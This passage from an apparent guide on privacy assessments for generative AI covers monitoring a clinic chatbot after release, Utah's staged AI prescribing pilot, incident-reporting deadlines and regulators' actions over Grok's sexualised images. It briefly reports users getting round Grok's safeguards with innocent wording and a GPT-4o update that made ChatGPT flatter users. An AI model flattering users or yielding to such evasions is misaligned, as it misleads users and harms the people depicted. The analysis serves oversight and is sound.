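The effect of supervision is harder to establish. The DPC believes it has secured "significant improvements", but it is judging its own work, and some companies might have made the same changes anyway. The published results also vary in depth, which a count of 180 products doesn't reflect. Etsy and OpenAI mainly rewrote their explanations, LinkedIn reduced the data it would use, and the companies in the December 2026 talks gave up an entire source of training data.

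Secrecy makes the results difficult to check. The DPC did not name the companies that had planned to train on private messages, so a user can't tell whether her own agent's developer was among them, and outside researchers don't know whose behaviour to test. Companies would reveal less about unreleased products if their competitors might read it, but this reason for secrecy weakens once a product is on sale. The DPC could then publish its recommendations and the company's replies, much as the ICO does with its sandbox projects.

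Critics also fear that a regulator that works this closely with companies will come to share their views, even without bad faith. After spending months improving a product and watching it launch, officials may find it awkward to declare it unlawful, even though they never approved it. The fear grew in October 2025, when Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney as a third data protection commissioner. She had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, and noyb and other campaigners objected to her appointment.

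The DPC's record offers some support for both sides. In 2022 the EDPB instructed it to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used special category data. The DPC challenged the EDPB's authority to do this in court and lost in January 2025. The dispute was partly about legal powers, but it shows that other European regulators thought the DPC had not investigated enough. On the other hand, the DPC took X to court about three months after X began processing the posts, and it fined TikTok a total of €530 million in 2025. Different deputy commissioners run supervision and large inquiries, which helps keep officials from judging their own advice, but both groups answer to the same three commissioners.

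A company that takes part should keep its own record of which version it showed the regulator, what the regulator recommended and what it did in response. If the clinic had met its regulator in September, they would have discussed a chatbot with a filter, but the one it launched in November worked differently. The clinic could not honestly have told patients that the regulator had seen the product they were using, let alone approved it.

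## Monitoring after release and reopening the assessment

The clinic's tests, like a meeting with a regulator, cover only the version that existed at the time. The chatbot opened in four branches on 23 November. Since then, patients have been able to use it in ways no tester tried, and both the developer and the clinic's IT staff can change it.

### What tests before release miss

The testers put 1,000 medical questions to the final version, while the four branches can expect about 50,000 conversations a month. A fault that occurs once in 20,000 conversations had roughly a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the test, but patients will encounter it two or three times a month. Patients will also do the things the clinic's record lists as untested, such as writing in other languages or pressing for advice after a refusal.

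Attackers also find new methods after release. If someone publishes a new way around a model's instructions in January, tests from the previous October won't have covered it, and a prankster can try it the same day.

The supplier may also change the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The clinic can reduce this risk by buying access to a fixed version of the model, with notice before the developer retires it. The AEPD's *Summary of Obligations and Recommendations for the Management of GenAI* (2026), which the Spanish regulator wrote for its own use of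 AI, recommends checking version control and the stability of the contract before buying a system.

New features can also be a reason to reopen the assessment. If the clinic gave its chatbot a memory, a husband who shares his wife's phone could get it to reveal what she had asked before. If an assistant that could only read the calendar were also allowed to act on patients' accounts, it could cancel a patient's chemotherapy as well as leak her appointments. Michelle Mello of Stanford calls one version of this problem "scope creep". She worries that once a customer has accepted an AI system, its vendor can make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

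### How to find faults in a live system

In January 2024, the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members include the ICO and Ofcom, held a workshop for 21 firms that were deploying generative AI. According to the DRCF (2024), after release these firms kept up support from their suppliers and collected user feedback on uptake, use and complaints.

Complaints reveal harm that happens outside the conversation, such as a patient fasting for a blood test that didn't require it. They are a poor way to find leaks, because a woman whose neighbour has learned of her appointment may never discover how the neighbour found out. They also overstate obvious faults, such as the chatbot refusing to help, and understate plausible but wrong instructions, because patients who receive them may be satisfied.

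To find faults that patients don't notice, someone has to read conversations. A nurse who reads 500 a month, at two minutes each, needs about 17 hours. She will probably see several examples of a fault that affects one conversation in 100. A fault that affects one in 10,000 will reach about five patients a month, but she has only a 5 per cent chance of reading any of their conversations. The clinic should choose her 500 at random, because a sample of suspicious conversations can't show how common a fault is. She can read the suspicious ones separately.

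Automated detectors can check every conversation, but only for the kinds of failure their designers thought of. The most reliable ones don't have to interpret language. For example, a program can compare each appointment in a reply with the logged-in patient's calendar and raise an alarm if they don't match. Another can count failed logins from one phone number. Detectors that judge meaning, such as whether a patient has described an emergency, make the same kinds of mistakes as automated graders, so the clinic must check a sample of what they pass as well as what they flag.

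Outside researchers sometimes find leaks. To report them, they need an address to write to, a person who will answer, and a promise that the clinic won't take legal action if they follow its rules. Without these, a researcher may publish the leak straight away or keep quiet. If the clinic also pays for reported flaws, as Snap did, it should pay only for attacks on its test copy with fictitious patients, because paying for attacks on the live calendar would encourage strangers to read real patients' records.

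The clinic should also repeat its old attacks and questions on a schedule, for instance monthly and after every update, and add some new attacks each time. Repeating the old tests is the best way to notice that a repair has stopped working or that the supplier has changed something without saying so. In October the chatbot chose an unsuitable sentence for 3 of 1,000 questions. If it did so for 15 of the same questions in January, the increase would probably not be due to chance.

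### Monitoring also uses personal data

The nurse who reads 500 conversations will learn who has a lump, who is pregnant and who is hiding an appointment from her husband. In a small town she may know some of these people. The patients gave this information to book an appointment, not to help the clinic check its software, so the DPIA has to treat monitoring as a separate purpose, with its own legal basis, retention period and list of who can read what. The clinic should also tell patients about the monitoring on the chatbot's first screen.

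Removing names, dates of birth and phone numbers before anyone reads a conversation protects patients' privacy, but it can hide the failure the clinic most wants to find. If the chatbot greets Mrs Keller by another patient's name and the software has deleted both names, the nurse will see nothing wrong. The program that compares replies with the calendar can check for this mistake instead, while the nurse reads conversations without names to look for bad advice. If she needs to identify a patient, for example to warn them, a second person can approve access and the system can log it.

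Retention causes a similar conflict, because the clinic deletes conversations after 90 days but may want to keep a failed one for years as a test question. It can rewrite the conversation with an invented patient and delete the original on time. Removing only the name may not be enough, since a rare disease and a clinic branch can together identify someone.

Monitoring may be the main privacy risk for the engineering firm with the writing assistant. The firm could have the IT department review only flagged cases and give managers totals without names.

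In its DPIA, the clinic should compare the risk that monitoring creates with the failures it is likely to catch. The clinic should drop any check that has found nothing useful after a fair trial.

### Less oversight in stages: Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health, and the system chooses from a list of approved creams and gels. It must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax a state rule, supervises the pilot with the agency that licenses doctors.

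The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of decreasing oversight. In the first, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review the prescriptions afterwards, every week. In the third, they check a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, plus every reported side effect or disagreement. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The company's patient numbers come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

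The table shows how common an error must be for each stage to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. It assumes one prescription per patient and, for the third stage, an invented volume of 2,000 prescriptions a month.

| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Error rate it would probably reveal | Chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 | When physicians could catch it |
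|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 3% | 10% | Before the patient gets the prescription |
| Second | 500 | 0.6% | 39% | Up to a week later |
| Third | 200 a month | 1.5% in one month | 18% a month | Up to a month later, or never |

At that volume, an error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would affect two patients a month in the third stage. On average, it would take more than five months for one of these errors to appear in the sample, and by then about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Reports of side effects might reveal the problem sooner, which is a good reason for physicians to review all of them. These figures hold only if physicians recognise the errors they see.

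To leave a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious side effects and written approval from the state. A hundred cases are too few to measure agreement well. A system that physicians agree with 92 per cent of the time would reach the target in about 18 per cent of 100-case trials, and one at 96 per cent would miss it in about 21 per cent. Nolla reports an agreement rate of just over 96 per cent in earlier cases.

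The office also requires that the system miss no "hard stops", such as pregnancy. This is sensible, but it is a weak test if few such patients sign up. If 10 of the first 100 patients should have been turned away and the system caught all 10, it might still miss one in four such patients later. Testing with fictitious patients would be quicker and safer. The office does say that outside auditors will stress-test the safeguards, and in describing the monitoring it calls for "hundreds of cases" before a pilot advances. The first 100 patients could supply that many only if many of them came back.

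Utah has set stricter conditions for two companies whose AI systems renew prescriptions. Legion Health needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic could at first advance after 250 renewals in total, but after its pilot started the office began requiring 250 in each group of medicines, so renewals of common drugs no longer count towards the total for rarer ones.

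A reviewer may disagree with an AI's recommendation even when it isn't wrong. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that the AI recommended, and in the other 9 per cent they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Two physicians may also disagree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to publish, every quarter, both the rate at which reviewers disagree with the AI and the rate at which they disagree with each other.

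Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic's agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April 2026 asked the office to suspend the programme. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The office replied to the board that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That answers the objection for the first stage, but the critics are mainly concerned about what happens after that stage.

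Staged oversight seems reasonable for acne cream, where most mistakes are mild and reversible, but the same numbers would be hard to defend for a drug that can stop someone's heart. Utah's best safeguard may be the return to full physician review when something goes seriously wrong. A severe side effect, a data breach or a critical failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to approving every prescription. Nolla also can't extend the system to new tasks on its own, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the approved plan.

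The clinic can use the same idea when it expands from 4 branches to 40. It should write down how many conversations it wants to see before expanding and which failures would make it return to 4.

### When to reopen the assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to review its DPIA, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. The AEPD tells its own staff to update DPIAs, where appropriate, when generative AI systems "undergo significant modifications". This advice does not bind companies, and the summary of it does not define "significant".

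A practical test is whether the change could make any sentence in the DPIA untrue or alter any of its risk ratings. New opening hours would not. A new model might, even if the supplier calls it a minor update, because the clinic based its ratings on tests of the old one. The risk can also change when the system doesn't, for example when a new attack becomes public. The clinic might agree on this list before launch:

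| Event | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat the old tests, add new ones and revise any rating that no longer holds | Before the switch, or within a week if there was no notice |
| The clinic adds memory, uploads, a new connection or the power to act | Revise the DPIA and test the new feature | Before release |
| New users, such as children, speakers of another language or more branches | Assess and test the risks to them | Before they get access |
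| A new purpose, such as training a model on conversations | Assess necessity and the legal basis again | Before the new use starts |
| Failures pass the agreed threshold | Switch off the feature, find the cause and rate the risk again | Same day for the switch, two weeks for the rating |
| Someone reports or publishes a new attack | Try it on the test copy | Five working days |
| Personal data leaks | Stop the leak, notify whoever the law requires and revise the DPIA | 72 hours for the regulator, one month for the DPIA |
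| None of these for a year | Check the whole DPIA against the live system | Every 12 months |

The 72-hour limit and the principle that the assessment precedes risky processing both come from the GDPR. The other time limits are choices that a smaller or riskier organisation might make differently. Each row also needs a named person, because a supplier's notice of a new model will often go to someone who has never read the DPIA.

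If the clinic tests an updated model and the results match the old ones, it can add the new version number, the results and the date to the log rather than write a new document. If the new results raise a residual risk to high, the same rules apply as before launch.

### Reporting when something goes wrong

If a receptionist discovers at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon that the chatbot has shown one patient's appointments to another, the clinic has until four o'clock on Monday to notify the data protection regulator. The 72-hour limit starts when the clinic becomes aware of the breach and includes the weekend. If the clinic doesn't yet know how many patients are affected, it can report what it knows and add the rest later. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must still record it. If the risk to patients is high, it must also tell them without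 undue delay. If the breach happens at the developer, the developer, as a processor, must inform the clinic, which then reports to the regulator.

The European Commission has proposed extending the 72-hour limit for reporting breaches to 96 hours and raising the threshold so that controllers would report only the more serious ones, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposal is part of the second omnibus law, which the EU institutions are still negotiating, so the 72-hour limit still applies. From June to August 2026, the EDPB also consulted on a common form for reporting breaches, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

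AI laws cover other kinds of harm and mostly place the duty on developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines in days.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller to the data protection regulator | 72 hours |
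| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatory to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |
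| California's frontier AI law | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for a critical safety incident |

Article 73 will matter in practice once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. In California, a developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Signatories to the EU code must also send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

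Which incidents developers must report under the EU AI Act is still in dispute. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A developer that is unsure whether it must report has good reason to do so, since an unnecessary report does it less harm than a missed deadline.

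If the clinic's chatbot gives a patient the wrong instructions and she ends up in hospital, the clinic might not have to report it under either the GDPR or the AI Act, because there may have been no leak of personal data and a booking chatbot is not a high-risk system. Health law may require a report, though. The clinic should still tell the developer, which may have a duty of its own and may be supplying the same model to hundreds of other clinics.

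## How regulators check the work and what happens when it falls short

When the clinic reports that its chatbot showed one patient's appointments to another, the data protection regulator may simply file the report, or it may ask for the DPIA, the test records and an explanation of why nobody noticed sooner. If the answers are poor, it has stronger powers. Regulators in several countries used such powers in 2026 after people edited photographs with the Grok chatbot to make strangers appear undressed.

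### The tools, from mildest to strongest

| Tool | What it means for the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | It may decline to answer, but that invites the next step | Ofcom asked X to explain Grok's images on 5 January 2026 |
| Binding information request | It must answer accurately, fully and on time | The AI Office's requests to model providers in August 2026 |
| The regulator's own tests | It doesn't choose what the regulator sees | Ofcom's audit of X and Grok in early 2026 |
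| Provisional findings | It can read the case against it and reply | The European Commission's findings on Meta's scam advertisements |
| Order | It must change what it does, or stop | Spain's suspension of facial recognition at AENA |
| Fine | It pays, and usually has to fix the fault too | Spain's €500,000 fine on FC Barcelona |
| Blocking | It loses its users in that country | A UK court order, if Ofcom applies for one |

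Regulators can often get developers to change their practices by asking questions. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that ten developers had changed their data practices after scrutiny from the UK regulator.

A company can be fined just for ignoring a binding request. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for failing to answer the regulator's request.

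The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, criticises Meta's assessment of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. One objection is that Meta did not sufficiently assess recurring scam tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures appearing to recommend an investment. The findings are provisional, and Meta can now inspect the file and reply. The Commission opened the case in April 2024, more than two and a half years before it published these findings.

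Some cases end in an agreement. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review reported hate and terrorist content faster and submit performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). X met the first targets, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom was still concerned about how it handled such content.

If a company neither persuades nor satisfies the regulator, the highest possible fine depends on which law it broke:

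| Law | Failure | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Missing or inadequate DPIA | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR | Using personal data unlawfully | €20 million or 4% |
| UK Online Safety Act | Breaking a safety duty, including risk assessment | £18 million or 10% |
| EU Digital Services Act | The same | 6% |
| EU AI Act | Breaking one of its bans | €35 million or 7% |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies. The GDPR sets a lower maximum fine for a bad assessment than for the unlawful processing that may result from it. The two online safety laws don't make this distinction.

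Blocking is rare. In the UK, Ofcom has to persuade a court that a block is proportionate and would prevent significant harm. The court can also order advertisers or payment companies to withdraw from a service. Ofcom (2026) does not expect to apply for such orders routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

### When the regulator does the testing

A regulator that reads only documents depends on what the company chose to write down. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), a page that Ofcom still updates, explains how its staff examine online services directly. In February and March 2026 they explored X, and Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, and recorded what they saw. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, calls this a "behavioural audit" and dates the announcement to 17 February.

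Ofcom has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell what its staff asked Grok for or how often Grok complied. The public announcement also gave X time to prepare. In summer 2026, Ofcom began checks on how platforms handle illegal content, for which its staff may use accounts that nobody can trace to it. It also planned to query several generative AI models through their paid APIs to see whether they produce content harmful to children.

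The Dutch Data Protection Authority has tested chatbots and published the results. In early 2025 it reported that the chatbots in nine companion and mental health apps often gave crude or even harmful answers, particularly to users in a crisis. Before the Dutch election that October, it gave four chatbots the opinions of invented voters, each designed to match a particular party, and asked which party suited each one. In 56 per cent of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first.

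After the election test, the regulator told voters not to use chatbots for this purpose while the warning could still help, and it fined nobody. Evidence that a regulator gathers for an enforcement case may stay confidential for a year or more while people keep using the product.

### What people could do with Grok

Grok's developer is xAI, a sister company of the social network X. The fullest official account of the scandal is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which describes three ways to use the chatbot:

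| Route | Operator | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account, which replies when a user mentions it on X | xAI | Everyone who can see the thread |
| Grok on X, a chat feature inside the social network | X | The user, and anyone with whom they share a link |
| The standalone Grok app and website | xAI | The same |

Grok could generate images from August 2024. The @Grok account gained this ability in March 2025 and could edit existing photos about a month later. In July a new model, Grok Imagine, was better at preserving the face of the person in the original. On 23 and 24 December 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including other people's.

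Anyone could now ask Grok to remove the clothes from a stranger's holiday photo. If they asked through @Grok, the picture appeared in public, often below the original. The woman in the photo did not need to be a Grok user, and nobody asked for her consent. The two companies said "adversarial users" got past the safeguards with innocent-sounding words.

X and xAI say they learned of the problem on 28 December and began removing images. On 8 January they stopped @Grok from answering such requests and restricted its image generation to paying users. They extended the block on such requests to the other two routes on 14 January.

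### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

News reports and campaigners often repeat that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children. The number is an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. Software flagged possible sexualised images of children, and researchers checked these by eye and found 101 in which the person was clearly under 18.

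101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

With only 101 examples, sampling error alone gives the figure a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition is a bigger problem, because "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, so some of the images might be legal. The researchers did not see the prompts or the original photos, so they could not tell which images showed real children or which originals were already sexualised. The figure therefore cannot be treated as a count of child sexual abuse images, or as a minimum.

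The estimates for all ages also vary with the definition. The estimate from the same sample was three million sexualised images of men, women and children. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated 1.8 million images of women alone. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a different collection of about 20,000 images and found that 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger. That figure covers children in any kind of picture and relies on a Google model's judgement of their ages, so it isn't directly comparable with the campaign group's figure, which is a quarter as high.

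The companies have not offered a better number. X told the Canadian commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. For its standalone service, xAI had no reliable way to count.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom opened its case on 12 January, a week after it first contacted X. The Online Safety Act had required X since March 2025 to have a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) covers whether X met that duty, whether it did enough to prevent and remove illegal images, and, originally, whether it protected children from pornography.

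Ofcom has no equivalent case against xAI, because the Act's rules on illegal content generally don't cover pictures that someone makes alone on the standalone Grok. It could examine only whether xAI needed age checks for pornography.

According to the Canadian report, the "Edit Image" button on X sent users to the standalone website, where Grok made the picture, and users could then post it on X. In the UK, the Act covers X but mostly doesn't cover the standalone website, so an image could leave a covered service to be edited and then return to it.

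On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case. Its evidence had shown that, under certain conditions, accounts without a verified age could open pornography that X had meant to restrict. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children from harmful content, making no finding on them. The case still covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images created or shared without consent, because both are illegal content.

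Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. If it believes X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. By early December, almost eleven months after the case opened, Ofcom had not announced one.

### Canada's findings, and the inquiries in Britain and Ireland

Whether privacy law applies depends on whose data a company uses, not on the type of service, so privacy regulators could investigate xAI as well as X. Canada's privacy commissioner opened complaints against both on 15 January and reported on 11 June. He found that they had used people's images without valid consent, for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

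The companies argued that the user who types the request decides what happens to the photo, and so bears the main responsibility. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made money from it.

His report also explains what their impact assessments had missed:

- **Late.** X assessed the image model it adopted in December 2024. It did not add Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after release and two months after the scandal.
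- **Wrong scope.** xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it considered just another way into existing services. The commissioner replied that posting the result in public changes the effect on the person in the picture.
- **Too optimistic.** xAI foresaw sexual exploitation and blackmail, but not that large numbers of users would make such images. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk, given its safeguards.

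The clinic could make a mistake similar to the second with its referral letters if it reasoned that an upload button adds no new purpose. The third mistake leaves out scale, since a rare failure can still happen thousands of times a day on a large platform.

X cited the December events in its updated assessment as evidence that its incident response worked, but the commissioner pointed out that X took eleven days to introduce the first technical block. X also reported that its measures had cut violations by about half, but it did not say how many there had been, so nobody could work out how many remained.

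Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused, saying that they were already taking all reasonable steps, but agreed to independent yearly audits and quarterly reports with evidence. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) notes that Canadian law gives him no power to issue orders. He has asked for that power and the power to fine. He considers the complaint justified and still unresolved. His caution looks reasonable, since Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found that Grok was still generating banned content.

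The ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they built in adequate safeguards. No outcome was known by early December.

Ireland's regulator, the DPC, began a formal inquiry into X the same month, separate from its 2024 court case over Grok's training. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, written in May, quotes the inquiry's scope, which includes the lawfulness of the processing, data protection by design and the duty to carry out a DPIA. The inquiry could settle whether companies need to reassess a feature that gives people a new way to access an existing model.

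### What X told the EU about Grok

The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) explains that the case also covers X's use of Grok to recommend posts.

X had already published three of the yearly risk reports that the Digital Services Act requires. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The omission matters more in the later reports, because the first reports under the Act were due in August 2023, before Grok's release that November.

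Vergnolle also found that the reports treated child protection mainly as a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", on the grounds that X had it under control.

Her full study is not yet published, although she offers copies on request. Until others can examine it, her legal argument about what counts as X's service deserves more caution than her account of the reports, which anyone can check. Her article contains no response from X. In Canada, X maintained that such images have no place on its platform and that it acts as soon as it learns of them. xAI came closest to defending the omission when it argued to the Canadian commissioner that @Grok did nothing new with people's data. That would be a weak defence under the EU's Digital Services Act, which is concerned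 with what spreads on a platform.

The Commission has recently shown that it will challenge the content of an assessment. Besides the Meta case, it announced provisional findings in November that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendations can lead users into long runs of videos about sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok and Meta had at least covered their services in their assessments, but X's case raises the more basic question of whether a platform can leave a product out altogether.

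### Italy's cases against Replika and OpenAI

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, acted against generative AI before most others. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop using Italians' data. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile users, and Replika had no real age check. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a valid legal basis to use the data, informing users poorly and failing to verify their ages. It also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

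OpenAI's case began similarly. In March 2023 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age.

In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. Its reasons included training ChatGPT without first identifying a proper legal basis, poor transparency, missing age checks and failure to report a data leak to the regulator. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

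The stop order therefore achieved more than the fine. It changed the product within weeks, and those changes did not depend on the outcome of the appeal. But stop orders also cut off every user, including those at no risk, before the regulator has proved its case, so they suit dangers that are serious and current. The Canadian commissioner wanted a similar measure for Grok Imagine but had no power to impose it.

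### What regulators punish

| Case | What started it | Main objection | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AENA and FC Barcelona, Spain | Use of facial recognition | The DPIA itself | Fines of about €10 million and €500,000 |
| Replika, Italy | Risk to children and vulnerable users | Legal basis, information, age checks | Stop order, then €5 million |
| OpenAI, Italy | A data leak and missing information | Legal basis, information, age checks, unreported leak | Stop order; fine reportedly annulled |
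| Grok, Canada | Sexualised images | Consent and purpose | Recommendations and promises |
| Grok, UK, Ireland and EU | Sexualised images | Includes the risk assessments | Open |
| Meta and TikTok, EU | Scams; harmful recommendations | Assessment and safeguards | Provisional findings |

In the completed generative AI cases, no regulator in the table fined a company solely because its assessment was missing, late or too narrow. The ICO's case against Snap was almost entirely about its DPIA, and the ICO closed it without a penalty once Snap had written a better one. The large fines imposed solely for a bad DPIA came from Spain and concerned facial recognition.

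Regulators usually open an investigation because of visible harm or the fear of it. They then use the company's assessment as evidence of what it knew and when. Canadian privacy law did not require X or xAI to write an assessment, but the privacy commissioner relied on the gaps in theirs to explain why their safeguards had failed. If xAI had written that strangers would use @Grok to publicly generate undressed images of people, it would have needed a much stronger reason to launch it.

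On 6 October, Ofcom opened a case against Meta over risk assessments themselves (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026). Together with the Commission's provisional findings, this case suggests that online safety regulators are beginning to treat a poor assessment as an offence, not just as background. None of these cases has produced a final decision yet.

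The US states of Oregon and Virginia took another route and sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026, as Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. The states allege that it misled consumers about how safe its AI products were. The claims are unproven, and Elon Musk has denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok, according to Robins-Early (2026) in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*. A lawsuit of this kind makes a company's public statements about safety testing part of the case, so a developer that advertises a rigorous red team should expect a court to ask for the transcripts.

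The clinic is unlikely to be fined for a weak DPIA as long as nothing goes wrong. If a patient is harmed, the regulator will review every risk rating in the DPIA in light of that harm.

### Enforce the old rules or add new ones?

The AI Act's ban on "nudification" tools, which also covers general image generators without reasonable safeguards, took effect on 2 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that another law was the best answer. X already had to assess its risks under the Digital Services Act, and she thinks the EU should first enforce that duty vigorously. If the Commission can't get results over child abuse images, which are the most clearly illegal, she sees little hope for harder subjects such as disinformation. The Canadian findings partly support her, since the commissioner found two violations under a general privacy law that doesn't mention deepfakes. Marsh, in *Sexualized images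 on X*, also wants the Commission to make more use of existing law. He says the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and that X blocked research into the problem by AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group where he works.

The case for new rules rests on gaps in existing ones. Ofcom could threaten X with a fine of up to 10 per cent of its revenue but could not investigate illegal images that people made on the standalone Grok. The Canadian commissioner could investigate both companies but could not fine either. The GDPR protects real people, so it offers little against realistic abuse images of children who don't exist. The EU ban covers those images and applies to the tool that generates them, whether or not anyone posts them.

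Other governments have also decided their laws were inadequate. Since 6 February it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. Later that month Prime Minister Keir Starmer moved to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act, according to City AM. In June the Canadian government introduced a bill with safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots.

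Each side is right about a different kind of company. X was a regulated platform that had a duty to assess what it added to its service, and a new ban would not have made it report more honestly. A small company that sells an undressing app and runs no social network has no such duty, so the ban fills a real gap there.

To enforce the ban, regulators will have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard, which is hard. A provider could say, as X and xAI did, that determined users got round its filters. Research on adaptive attacks suggests that they nearly always can, so a rule that required perfect filters would ban every image generator. It would be fairer to judge a provider on whether ordinary users can easily get the images, how quickly it reacts, and whether it looked for the weakness before release. The AI Office, which will probably supervise systems like Grok, could check most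 of this from a dated red team record. If there is no record, it can test the system itself.
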